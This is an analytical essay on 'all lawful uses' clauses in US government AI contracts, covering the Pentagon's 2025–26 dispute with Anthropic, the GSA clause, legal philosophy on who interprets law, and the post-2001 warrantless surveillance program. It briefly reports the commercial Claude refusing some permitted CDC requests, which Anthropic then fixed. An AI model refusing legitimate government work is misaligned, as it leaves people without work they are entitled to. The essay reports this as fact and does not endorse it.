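# "All lawful uses" clauses in government AI contracts when the government interprets the law

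## What an "all lawful uses" clause says and how it became a US government demand

In the fall of 2025, the US Department of Defense wanted to add Anthropic's AI model Claude to GenAI.mil, the platform that gives its staff access to commercial AI. (The department, commonly called the Pentagon, has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.) Anthropic's terms for military work ruled out two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon system kills without a human decision. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department use Claude "for all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

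Suppose a military office wants to use Claude to analyze records on millions of Americans, and government lawyers have concluded that this is legal. If the work amounts to mass surveillance, Anthropic's terms forbid it regardless. Under the Pentagon's provision, the work is allowed unless a court disagrees with the lawyers, and a court may never hear of it because it involves national security. The dispute raises the broader question of whether legality is an adequate limit on a government's use of AI when that government is usually the first to interpret the law and often the only one to do so.

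### The clause and the usage policy it displaces

An "all lawful uses" clause is a contract term that lets the customer use an AI system for anything the law permits. The wording is "any lawful use" in Pentagon orders, "all lawful purposes" or "lawful operational use" in some contracts, and "any lawful Government purpose" in a draft for civilian agencies. Each version removes the supplier's judgement about acceptable uses from the contract. The government must follow the law with or without a contract, so the clause by itself adds no further limit.

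AI companies normally sell under a usage policy, which lists things that customers agree not to do and can prohibit legal conduct. Anthropic's policy for defence work was looser than its commercial one. As of January 2026 it permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

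The policy was also weaker than the public argument about it might suggest. The Pentagon wanted to remove a promise it had made as a customer, which the district court described as a purely contractual limit. According to the court, Anthropic could not enforce the limit by technical means or directly see what the Pentagon did with the model. Software on the government version of Claude scored prompts for risk, but it could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

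A model may refuse a request that the contract allows, because developers train models to decline some requests and filters around a model may block others. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that the Pentagon's demand for models without "usage policy constraints" covers guardrails and refusals as well as contract language. Records from a lawsuit by the news site The Intercept fit that reading. The military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026).

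### The layers of law behind the word "lawful"

For a US agency, "lawful" can refer to at least four kinds of rule, which differ greatly in who can change them.

| Layer | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | The Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches and seizures | Congress and the states together, by amendment; courts can also revise its accepted meaning |
| Statute | The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto |
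| Executive order or presidential memorandum | Executive Order 12333, on intelligence activities | The president alone |
| Department directive | Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems | The Pentagon's leadership |

The executive branch, which is also the customer, controls everything in the last two rows and can change it quickly. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, President Trump rescinded and replaced the previous administration's memorandum on AI in national security. He ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year, and called for a classified annex. None of this needed a vote in Congress. The memorandum forbids the national security agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", but under its closing provisions it gives nobody a right to enforce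 that ban against the government in court.

Which of the rules in the table the word "lawful" covers is open to argument. An official who ignores a department directive breaks an internal rule. Whether that also makes the use "unlawful" under a contract depends on how the contract defines the term, and the phrase "all lawful uses" alone doesn't define it. A supplier that relies on Directive 3000.09 for protection may find that the clause never covered it, or that the customer can rewrite it.

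Officials can also change what they are allowed to do by reinterpreting a rule instead of rewriting it. The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), part of the Justice Department, is especially important here because it advises the president and the agencies on what the law allows. The rest of the executive branch treats its written opinions as binding, and the office keeps many of them confidential. Its lawyers work for the executive branch they advise, and a court will review their interpretation only if someone brings a suitable case.

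The FISA court, which Congress created in the 1978 act, consists of serving federal judges who rule on government requests for surveillance to gather foreign intelligence. Unlike OLC, the judges are independent of the executive. But they work mostly in secret, and usually only the government appears before them.

### From four agreements to an ultimatum

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The companies were to develop AI workflows for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Anthropic's agreement was a two-year prototype deal under an "other transaction agreement", a flexible form of defence contract outside the standard federal procurement rules.

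Usage restrictions did not prevent the government from adopting Claude at that stage. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's security agency had granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance with the restrictions in force, after 18 months of vetting. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the civilian government, announced an agreement to offer the government version of Claude to all three branches.

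The dispute began with the plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December 2025 until 4 March 2026. On weapons, Anthropic objected that Claude was not yet reliable enough. On surveillance, the company wrote that "AI fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans", and that existing law did not address the change. If that is right, a clause that relies on existing law cannot meet the objection.

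On 9 January 2026, in the middle of this exchange, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy. He did so in one of three coordinated memoranda issued that day, which he followed with a speech on 12 January, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The memorandum is a strategy paper mostly about speed, but near its end the Department of War (2026) committed itself to "utilize models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth then directed the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to put standard "any lawful use" language, within 180 days, into any contract through which the department procures AI services. That is broad enough to cover contracts with integrators, the firms that build someone else's model into their own systems.

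The published memorandum does not define "lawful" or set out a procedure for settling disagreements about it. Hegseth also used it to create a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements that do not come from statute, and to order the department's AI office to bring existing AI policy guidance into line with the new strategy. The memorandum therefore made law the only limit on suppliers' products while loosening some of the internal rules that a supplier might have assumed were part of that law.

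Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February with other representatives of both sides. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. Anthropic had until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Alternatively, the government would invoke the Defense Production Act, which might let it compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger and the second treats it as indispensable.

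Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted.

### The break with Anthropic and the deals that followed

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including business unrelated to the military. Formal action on the designation followed on 3 March.

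OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's declaration and published part of the wording on 28 February. The two sides had negotiated it in a few days, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the deal was "rushed". According to Tillipman, the published text starts from "any lawful use" and addresses surveillance and autonomous weapons by referring to existing laws and department policies. On 2 March, after a public backlash, Altman announced an amendment on domestic surveillance.

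Other suppliers followed. Press reports of a classified deal with Google appeared in late April, and the Pentagon reached further agreements with AI companies for "lawful operational use" of their models. Toh and Mullins (2026) write in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that these deals appear to give the department more control over how it uses the models in military operations. The Pentagon wanted that control because, in its view, no single company should be able to set rules for the armed forces.

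The June presidential memorandum extended the idea beyond the Pentagon to the intelligence agencies and every other body with a national security role. It does not use the phrase "any lawful use". Instead, the White House directed agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that the armed forces depend on, disable it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The policy targets a supplier's practical ability to stop any use, lawful or not, whereas an "all lawful uses" clause removes its right to object to lawful uses.

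The Pentagon took longer to remove Claude than Hegseth had announced. His six-month period would have ended on 27 August, but a memorandum of 6 March from the Pentagon's chief information officer moved the deadline to 2 September, and a second one, of 2 April, moved it to 29 September (Breaking Defense, 2026). The two memoranda are almost identical, but the later one no longer calls Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". In late October, Toh and Mullins still found it unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement.

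According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic sued in two courts, under a different procurement statute in each. The district court in California held most of the measures before it unlawful on 27 August 2026, but a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of the company on 25 September.

### The 180-day deadline and the civilian clause

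Hegseth's 180-day deadline passed on 8 July 2026. A law firm's commentary on LexBlog had described the planned contract language as "not yet publicly released", and it remains unclear whether the Pentagon ever issued one standard text. The known agreements were negotiated separately. This matters for judging the policy from outside, because the definitions and exceptions that accompany "any lawful use" may differ considerably between contracts.

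The civilian side is easier to follow because GSA published its drafts. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out on 6 March, a week after the break with Anthropic. It would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the duration of the contract. Under the draft, the system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's discretionary policies.

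Two provisions softened these terms. Suppliers would not have had to retrain a model or change its weights, the numerical values that training produces. The ban therefore applied most clearly to filters and account rules, and its effect on refusals learned in training was uncertain. The parties to an individual order could also agree to change the licence, so the broad grant was a default that a supplier with enough bargaining power might narrow.

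Industry objected, and in June GSA narrowed the clause. The revised draft limited the licence to the purposes and scope of work in the particular contract or order, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A company that sells a model for processing benefit claims can therefore tell from the order which uses it has agreed to. The March wording would also have licensed the model for any other lawful government purpose.

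GSA then issued a final version as a class deviation, a departure from its procurement regulation that works as policy until the agency rescinds it or completes formal rulemaking. It took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) lists many changes from the June draft, including a right for the government to suspend use of a model at any time, but mentions none to the scope of the licence. The law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that, where the clause applies, it overrides any conflicting company policy or terms of service. A civilian supplier's usage policy can therefore still forbid a lawful use, but only where the prohibition does not conflict with the clause.

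## Why the power to interpret a rule matters as much as the rule

The limits that OpenAI has published from its Pentagon contract mostly refer to existing authorities such as the Fourth Amendment, FISA and Directive 3000.09, according to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). Two competent lawyers can read that list and disagree about whether it allows a particular search of Americans' records. Whoever settles the disagreement has interpretive authority, the power to decide in practice what a rule means in a given case. This need not be the highest legal authority. If an agency acts on a lawyer's advice this week, the lawyer has interpretive authority at that point, even if a court could reject the advice three years later.

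### Four meanings of "lawful"

Take again the military office that wants to run an AI model over records on millions of Americans. Someone who calls the work lawful could mean any of the following:

- The law, correctly read, permits it.
- A court that heard the case to the end would hold that the law permits it.
- The government's lawyers have advised that the law permits it.
- The person at the keyboard believes that the law permits it.

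"This use is lawful" can mean that the law permits the use, that a court would uphold it, that government lawyers have advised that it is lawful, or that an analyst believes it is. These claims are all true or all false in easy cases, so nobody needs to tell them apart, but they can differ in hard ones. Courts make mistakes, government lawyers can misjudge what a court would do, and an analyst may never have read the lawyers' advice or may remember it as broader than it was.

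A contract that says only "lawful" most naturally refers to the correct reading of the law, and in court the judge's reading would be treated as the correct one. On this view, a use that government lawyers wrongly approved breaches the contract from the first day. But the breach has no consequences until somebody establishes it, and in the meantime officials act on the lawyers' advice. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, a commentary on the dispute, says that without relevant case law, it's hard to imagine the Pentagon giving up a use of AI for fear of an "exotic hypothetical interpretation" of the Constitution.

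A clause also needs to specify which date's law applies, because statutes and directives change. OpenAI's national security lead has said that the company meant the law at the time of signing. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a blog post on the deal, doubts that contract law usually works that way. Even if it did, when government lawyers write a new opinion on a 1978 statute, they normally present it as what the statute has always meant. Fixing the law as of signing would therefore fix the statute's text but not the government's interpretation of it.

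The two parties may also understand the word "lawful" differently without knowing it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* infers from Hegseth's public position that the government considers domestic mass surveillance legal in some cases, and asks which forms, if any, OpenAI believes the law permits. If the Pentagon would answer differently, the two have signed a contract without agreeing on what it allows. The company can't discover this by reading the statutes if the government's interpretation is classified.

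### Hart's scorer

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart explained what it means to give someone the last word. He argued against the claim that the law is simply whatever the courts say it is, and tested that claim by applying it to a game.

Players often keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule, and they mostly agree. If they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final, their own counts no longer affect the result, so in one sense "the score is what the scorer says it is". But the scoring rule hasn't changed, and the scorer's job is to apply it. If a drunk or dishonest scorer records a run in cricket when the batsman never moved, the run counts even though the ruling is wrong.

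Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", whose only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. A player who announces the score in that game can only be predicting what the scorer will say. The scorer cannot be mistaken, because there is no other standard for the score.

An ordinary scoring rule has a core of settled meaning, which the scorer isn't free to ignore, and an uncertain margin where the scorer has to choose. A game can survive a few plainly wrong rulings. But if they become frequent and the players accept them, Hart says, it has become a different game, even though nobody announced a new rule.

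The government has a good answer to the complaint that having the final say on what the law means amounts to lawlessness. Somebody must have the last word, and a right of appeal only moves it to somebody else, who is also fallible. Like a player who disputes the score, a supplier that calls a use unlawful may be right and still not change the result.

The analogy also reveals two weaknesses in the government's position. First, Hart thought that a rule binds judges only while most of them comply with it and most people would criticize a departure as wrong. Everyone at a cricket match can see whether the batsman ran, but when both the use of an AI system and the legal opinion behind it are classified, few people can criticize the ruling, and outsiders have trouble telling whether government lawyers are applying the rule or using their own discretion. Second, those lawyers work for the customer,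 whereas Hart's scorer doesn't belong to either team.

*Final But Not Infallible*, a 1998 conference paper, explains that a judge who delivers a verdict both ends the dispute and claims that the outcome is right in law. Because of that claim, the judge owes the parties reasons, which the losing party can attack on appeal. A secret executive opinion may also contain careful reasons, but the people it affects never get to answer them.

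### Hoadly, Jackson and Fuller on the last word

In a sermon before the king on 31 March 1717, Benjamin Hoadly, the Bishop of Bangor, said that whoever has "an absolute Authority to interpret" laws is "truly the Law-giver", rather than the person who first wrote them. Hart attacked this view and traced it to Hoadly's sermon.

In his sermon *The Nature of the Kingdom, or Church, of Christ*, Hoadly argued that no clergy could have absolute authority to interpret Christ's laws. Christ does not step in to correct misreadings, so the interpreters would be ruling in his place, whether or not they agreed with him. Hoadly was much less worried about ordinary government. He said people other than the legislators may sometimes have to interpret the laws, but their authority isn't absolute, because the legislators are "Witnesses to what passes in the World" and can take the interpretation back.

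That qualification is more useful for judging AI contracts than the famous line. By Hoadly's standard, Congress remains the lawgiver as long as it can see how the executive interprets its statutes and can correct those interpretations. Corrections are already hard to make because the president can veto them. Secrecy makes them harder, because legislators can't overrule an interpretation they don't know about.

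Courts are the other check, but Justice Robert Jackson gave a reason not to expect too much of them. In a separate opinion in *Brown v. Allen* (1953), a U.S. Supreme Court case about when federal courts may re-examine state prisoners' convictions, he observed that when one court reviews another, it reverses a share of the decisions. Those reversals reflect a difference in outlook and don't prove that justice is better done. A court above the Supreme Court would reverse many of the Supreme Court's own reversals. He and his fellow justices were "infallible only because we are final". On Hart's account even that concedes too much, since a final ruling can still be wrong. The case for outside review therefore has to rest mainly on the reviewers' independence from the customer, because outsiders won't always read the law better.

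In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, a reply to Hart about Nazi Germany, the American legal theorist Lon Fuller (1958) wrote that he could imagine no greater "legal monstrosity" than a secret statute. But he saw that a regime didn't need one. Unpublished instructions to officials could impose "an outrageous interpretation" on any published law, so in a sense every law had a secret meaning.

One of Fuller's examples shows how courts can remove a limit from a statute by interpreting it. A 1938 statute set the death penalty for anyone who "publicly" sought to undermine the German people's will to fight. Nazi courts generally disregarded the word "publicly" and applied the statute to private remarks as well. In 1944 a military tribunal sentenced a soldier to death after he criticized Hitler to his wife at home.

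In most societies, Fuller wrote, "the tacit restraints of legal decency" keep this problem under control. But he thought that probably every modern state had faced it in some form, most often through unpublished administrative directions. Officials issue these in good faith as internal matters, but the directions can still seriously affect citizens' rights. OLC's confidential opinions are far closer to this milder case than to Hitler's orders.

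### Judging one's own cause

A quicker objection to the clause is that nobody should be the judge in their own cause. This maxim appears in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code, and the US Supreme Court has called it "a mainstay of our system of government". In the leading English precedent, *Dr. Bonham's Case* of 1610, the court held that a college of physicians with power to punish unlicensed practice could not be both judge and party. A Pentagon that decides whether its own use of a model is lawful seems to be in the same position.

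Adrian Vermeule, a Harvard law professor, argues in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012) that the maxim that no one should judge their own case is a "misleading half-truth" and that American public law constantly departs from it. Many state legislators set their own salaries. Agencies write rules, prosecute violations and decide the resulting cases. Supreme Court justices rule on requests for their own recusal.

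Vermeule gives two kinds of justification for arrangements that let someone judge their own cause. Sometimes no impartial decision-maker exists, so whoever holds the power will be judging their own cause. In other cases an impartial one is available, but using it would sacrifice too much expertise, institutional independence, or willingness among officials to act. He therefore argues that a critic must show not only that an arrangement violates the maxim against judging one's own cause, but also that the conflict is avoidable and that avoiding it would be better overall.

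Both justifications apply to AI contracts. If the power to interpret the limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude moves from the Pentagon to Anthropic, a company with commercial interests becomes the judge of its own contract. Courts are more impartial, but they are slow, and judges usually know less about military operations than the government's lawyers do. Defenders of the government's position add that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. How much weight these points deserve depends partly on how self-serving the government's interpretations have been, which is a factual question that the maxim can't settle.

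### The argument in five premises

The case against treating legality as an adequate limit can be set out as follows:

1. A limit constrains a customer only if something besides the customer's own say settles what it forbids, in time to matter.
2. In national security work, the executive branch's reading of the law governs at the moment of use.
3. That reading can depart far from what informed outsiders would accept.
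4. The executive often keeps its reading secret.
5. Courts correct a wrong reading late or never.

Premise 1 is the easiest to attack, because people often follow rules without supervision. For example, if an official reads FISA, concludes that a search would be illegal and drops it, the law has constrained that official without any outsider being involved. So the premise is false if "constrains" means "affects what the customer does", but far more plausible if it means "gives the supplier something to rely on". A supplier wants protection whether the official in charge reads the law generously or strictly, and it can't know in advance which kind of official that will be.

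The premise also casts doubt on Anthropic's contractual restrictions, which its supporters may not want. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports an argument that nobody can distrust the government's reading of laws and contracts and still believe that those restrictions would have held. The argument has some force, because "mass surveillance" needs interpreting as well, and the Pentagon would have been the first to interpret it. The site replies that Anthropic wanted explicit exclusions to narrow the room for interpretation, whatever "lawful" turned out to mean. In Hart's terms, an exclusion has an uncertain margin too, but a new OLC opinion about a surveillance statute doesn't change the exclusion's core. The supplier can also read the exclusion's whole text. The objection therefore shows that a named exclusion is an imperfect limit, but not that it is as weak as a bare reference to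 the law.

Premise 2 is well supported, since officials follow OLC's opinions without waiting for a court. Contract wording can reinforce this. According to an analysis on the legal site Lawfare, setting limits by reference, as OpenAI's terms do, "effectively shifts interpretation to the Pentagon". Enforcement then depends on authorities that the government controls. The premise does not imply that the government's reading is correct or that a court would have to accept it.

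The evidence for premise 3 is historical and includes the memoranda that Justice Department lawyers wrote to justify surveillance after 2001, and the FISA court's later approval of the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. One bad reading of the law is enough to show that such readings can occur, but a supplier deciding whether to sign needs to know how often they occur and how far they go.

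The executive publishes some of its legal interpretations but not others. When a wrong interpretation is unpublished, it is harder to correct because outside critics can't object and most legislators can't intervene.

The strongest support for premise 5 comes from surveillance. Courts hear a case only from someone with standing, which roughly means someone who can show a concrete injury. The executive claims that the president has inherent constitutional power to authorize surveillance for foreign intelligence, and courts have broadly declined to grant standing to people who wanted to test that claim, according to Astral Codex Ten. Judges can move faster when the injury is public. The district court in California ruled for Anthropic within months after Hegseth publicly declared it a supply chain risk. But people whose records a classified program has searched may never find out.

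### A strong conclusion and a weak one

Critics of the clause draw two conclusions from this argument. The stronger one is that the clause limits nothing, because officials do as they wish and their lawyers call it lawful afterwards. The clause would then be like Hart's game of scorer's discretion. The weaker conclusion is that the clause limits less than it seems to, because government lawyers do rule some things out but draw the line somewhere other than where a supplier would expect from reading the public law.

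The five premises support the weak conclusion but not the strong one. Government lawyers who work in secret, for one party to the contract, and with little fear of correction might still apply the rule faithfully. The strong conclusion also requires that these lawyers interpret the law to allow whatever officials want, which only evidence about how they behave could establish.

Refusals by government lawyers would be the most informative evidence. If the lawyers secretly told officials that a program they badly wanted was illegal, and the officials then stopped or changed it, the law would have limited them with no outsider watching. The strong conclusion would be false for that case. That conclusion would gain support if the lawyers approved every program they reviewed, or if officials routinely replaced or ignored lawyers who refused.

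Hart conceded that a judge might decide by hunch and then choose a rule as cover. But one sign that people really accept a rule is that they criticize their own departures from it as well as other people's. When government lawyers withdraw their own office's earlier opinion as legally wrong, they treat the statute as having a meaning that an opinion can misstate. The same episode supports the weaker conclusion that the power to interpret a rule matters, because the wrong reading governed until they withdrew it.

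Legal opinions that have since become public provide another test of the weak conclusion. If most of them matched how outside lawyers had already read the law, the clause would limit the government about as much as it seems to. If they differed widely from those readings, that would show that suppliers can't learn from the published law what they have agreed to.

The government legal opinions that have become public are a skewed sample. Leaks probably over-represent aggressive opinions, while officials who choose what to declassify have reason to prefer respectable ones. If government lawyers quietly refuse to approve a program, there may be no program for anyone to expose. The record of surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001 is unusually useful because it draws on leaks, official investigations and declassified documents, and includes refusals as well as approvals.

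## How executive branch lawyers reread surveillance statutes after 2001

On 4 October 2001, three weeks after the 11 September attacks, President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to gather intelligence by intercepting communications inside the United States without a court order, in a program code-named Stellar Wind. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, had asked the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, whether the agency could do more against terrorism, and Hayden had answered that it could not within its existing authorities. Bush then gave the agency new authority himself, without a new statute from Congress.

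This account comes from the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), for which the inspectors general, or internal watchdogs, of five agencies interviewed about 200 people. FISA remained in force throughout, so government lawyers had to find a reading of it that allowed the program before they could call the program legal. They eventually produced two such readings.

### What FISA said about its own reach

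FISA generally requires the government to get an order from the FISA court before it intercepts communications on US soil for foreign intelligence. The government must show probable cause that the person or group it wants to monitor is a foreign power or acts for one. Terrorist groups and their members can qualify. Three provisions bear on whether a president can skip the court:

- It is a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to conduct electronic surveillance under official authority "except as authorized by statute".
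- FISA and the criminal wiretap laws "shall be the exclusive means by which electronic surveillance" may take place.
- After Congress declares war, the president may conduct surveillance without a court order for 15 days. The drafters chose that period to give Congress time to consider amending the law.

Congress also repealed an older provision that said the wiretap laws did not limit the president's constitutional power to gather foreign intelligence. In their final report, the drafters acknowledged that the Supreme Court might not accept the exclusivity rule, writing that it "does not foreclose a different decision by the Supreme Court". The Department of Justice's *Legal Authorities Supporting the Activities of the National Security Agency* (2006) later used that remark against the statute. But the drafters also said they wanted courts to apply the test from Justice Jackson's opinion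 in *Youngstown* (1952), the case in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Jackson wrote that when a president acts against the will of Congress, his power is "at its lowest ebb".

### Yoo's memorandum of November 2001

John Yoo, a deputy in OLC, signed the first opinion on the program on 2 November 2001, four weeks after it began. Attorney General John Ashcroft had already certified the program's "form and legality" on the day he first learned of it.

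In *Constitutionality of Expanded Electronic Surveillance Techniques Against Terrorists* (2001), Yoo acknowledged how new the program was. The first authorization covered even purely domestic calls between US citizens, if there was probable cause to believe one of them was a terrorist. A draft renewal limited content interception to international communications, which Yoo said somewhat reduced "the revolutionary nature" of the original. The NSA could also collect addressing information, such as dialed numbers, on a broader basis. Yoo did not believe the program could meet FISA's standards. A FISA application must identify its target with some precision, and he thought the law was unlikely to allow surveillance of entire communications networks.

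He therefore had to argue that FISA did not bind the president. He said the president's power as commander in chief included an inherent power to search without a warrant for national security purposes, and he cited several federal appeals court decisions and OLC opinions from the Carter and Clinton administrations. He argued that Congress could not restrict such searches, just as it could not interfere with the conduct of hostilities.

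The court decisions concerned surveillance from before FISA, so they support the claim that a president could act when Congress had said nothing, but not the claim that he could act after Congress had forbidden it. *Youngstown* addresses that second situation, and Yoo left the case out of his memoranda on the program. The inspectors general noted that Justice Jackson's analysis in that case became an important factor when OLC later reconsidered Yoo's work.

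Yoo acknowledged that FISA "purports to be" the exclusive statutory means of surveillance for foreign intelligence, but said that reading it as a real restriction would make it unconstitutional. He treated it as a "safe harbor", meaning that courts would presume a search was reasonable if the government had a FISA warrant, but a search without one need only satisfy the Fourth Amendment. This reading is hard to reconcile with the text, since Congress would have had little reason to punish people with prison for skipping an optional procedure.

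The last step relied on two rules of interpretation. Courts try to read statutes in ways that avoid constitutional conflicts, and they sometimes expect a clear statement from Congress before finding that it has restricted the president. Yoo wrote that FISA contained no clear statement that Congress meant to restrict warrantless national security searches, and that lawyers therefore had to read it as not restricting them.

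Yoo's successors in OLC objected that he had never mentioned the 15-day rule for declared wars. If Congress allowed 15 days of warrantless surveillance after declaring war, it had evidently considered wartime and decided that the ordinary procedure should resume after those 15 days. Steven Bradbury, who later ran OLC, rejected the same claim about FISA in January 2009 when he reviewed another Yoo memorandum, from 2002, calling the claim "problematic and questionable, given FISA's express references to the President's authority".

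The steps also depend on one another, because the rule about avoiding conflicts applies only if the statute raises a serious constitutional doubt, and that doubt came from Yoo's very broad view of presidential power. A lawyer who starts from that view can find a constitutional problem in almost any statute that limits surveillance, and can then interpret the statute so that the limit doesn't apply. Yoo also wrote that even if FISA's penalties applied by their terms, nobody could enforce them against surveillance that the president had directly ordered to defend the nation.

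His argument about Executive Order 12333, which restricts intelligence collection inside the United States, is more conventional and probably matters more for AI contracts. He argued first that the program did not violate the order's text, and second that even if it did, an executive order cannot bind a president, who modifies or waives it simply by departing from it and need not make the waiver public. If that is right, a supplier whose contract limits the customer to what the order permits may be relying on a text that the president has secretly set aside.

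### Who could read the opinion

Bush personally decided who could know about the program, except for the people who operated it. Until May 2003, only three Justice Department officials outside the FBI had access: Ashcroft, Yoo, and James Baker, the department's counsel for intelligence policy. Jay Bybee, who headed OLC and supervised Yoo, did not have access. He told investigators that he was "surprised" and "a little disappointed" to learn from press reports that Yoo had worked on it.

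Colleagues at OLC normally review its opinions rigorously, but Yoo recorded in his memorandum that this one had skipped the usual process because it was sensitive and time was short. In May 2002 he gave much the same reasoning in a letter from the Office of Legal Counsel (2002) answering questions from Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, the FISA court's presiding judge. He conceded in the letter that such surveillance would be "in tension with" FISA. But Kollar-Kotelly had no case before her in which to rule on his answer.

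The president renewed the program roughly every 45 days. Before each renewal, intelligence officials wrote an assessment of the terrorist threat, which staff came to call the "scary memos". CIA lawyers reviewed early drafts and asked analysts for more material if the case for renewal was not compelling. No director of central intelligence ever withheld a signature from an assessment. OLC then advised whether the threat still made the searches reasonable under the Fourth Amendment. In these reviews, officials considered whether the threat was still serious enough but took Yoo's reading of FISA for granted.

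Ashcroft's certification had practical value even though no law required it. Alberto Gonzales, then White House counsel, said that it reassured the NSA and that people at cooperating private companies needed to know the attorney general had approved. Hayden took Ashcroft's signature as assurance that the program was lawful. Ashcroft, however, later wrote that he had been certifying the program while misunderstanding what some of its activities were.

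The Justice Department's inspector general concluded in 2009 that it was "extraordinary and inappropriate" to rely on a single lawyer, John Yoo, for the first legal assessment. He found that the lack of review contributed to an analysis that was "at a minimum" factually flawed, because Yoo had not accurately described some of the NSA's activities. Neither Yoo nor Ashcroft gave the inspector general an interview. The published conclusions cover how the department reached its legal view but do not settle whether the program was legal.

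### The confrontation of March 2004

Yoo left in May 2003. The White House chose Patrick Philbin, another Justice Department official, to replace him as adviser on the program. Philbin persuaded the vice president's counsel to give Jack Goldsmith, who became head of OLC that October, access to it. Both men soon doubted Yoo's reasoning and his account of the facts. Philbin began raising concerns with Ashcroft in August 2003, but he and Goldsmith advised Ashcroft to keep certifying the program while they prepared a new analysis.

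On 5 March 2004, with a renewal due within days and Ashcroft in hospital, Gonzales asked Goldsmith to confirm in writing that Yoo's opinions "covered the program". Goldsmith, Philbin and James Comey, the deputy attorney general, reread the opinions and decided they did not cover some of what the NSA was doing. They told the White House those activities should stop. Vice President Dick Cheney warned Comey that he would be risking thousands of lives.

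On the evening of 10 March, Gonzales and Andrew Card, the president's chief of staff, took the renewal to Ashcroft's hospital room for him to sign. By Comey's account, Ashcroft repeated the department's objections and said that Comey was now the attorney general. Bush signed the renewal the next morning anyway, and Gonzales certified it in place of the Justice Department. In the new text, Bush asserted that his power as commander in chief overrode any contrary law, including FISA.

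Comey, Goldsmith and FBI director Robert Mueller each drafted a resignation letter. Mueller wrote that he would have to withdraw the FBI from the program unless the attorney general clarified its legality. On 12 March, Bush met Comey and then Mueller, who told him that a presidential order alone could not assure that the FBI's actions were legal. Comey sent the White House a memorandum on 16 March saying that some activities still lacked a legal basis and should end at once. Gonzales replied that the president had "addressed definitively" how the executive branch was to interpret the law. A day later Bush gave way, modifying some activities and ending others that the department considered unsupported.

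Government lawyers do not always approve what officials want. In March 2004, the administration's own lawyers said that surveillance activities the White House badly wanted were illegal, and the activities stopped without the involvement of a court or outside critic.

The dispute is weaker evidence that internal lawyers are a dependable limit. The program had already run for 29 months. The lawyers could object only because the White House had let them read the file, and the White House might have picked a less critical successor to Yoo. The formal rules also favored the president. In a one-page memorandum of 12 March, Goldsmith himself advised that Bush's decision that the program was legal bound the entire executive branch, including Comey, and Comey did not order the FBI to pull out. The legal advice seems to have prevailed mainly because so many senior officials were ready to resign over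 it.

They also won only part of the argument. The warrantless interception of international communications continued under presidential authority until early 2007. Later disclosures showed that the dispute was mainly over the bulk collection of data about internet communications, which resumed in July 2004 with the FISA court's approval.

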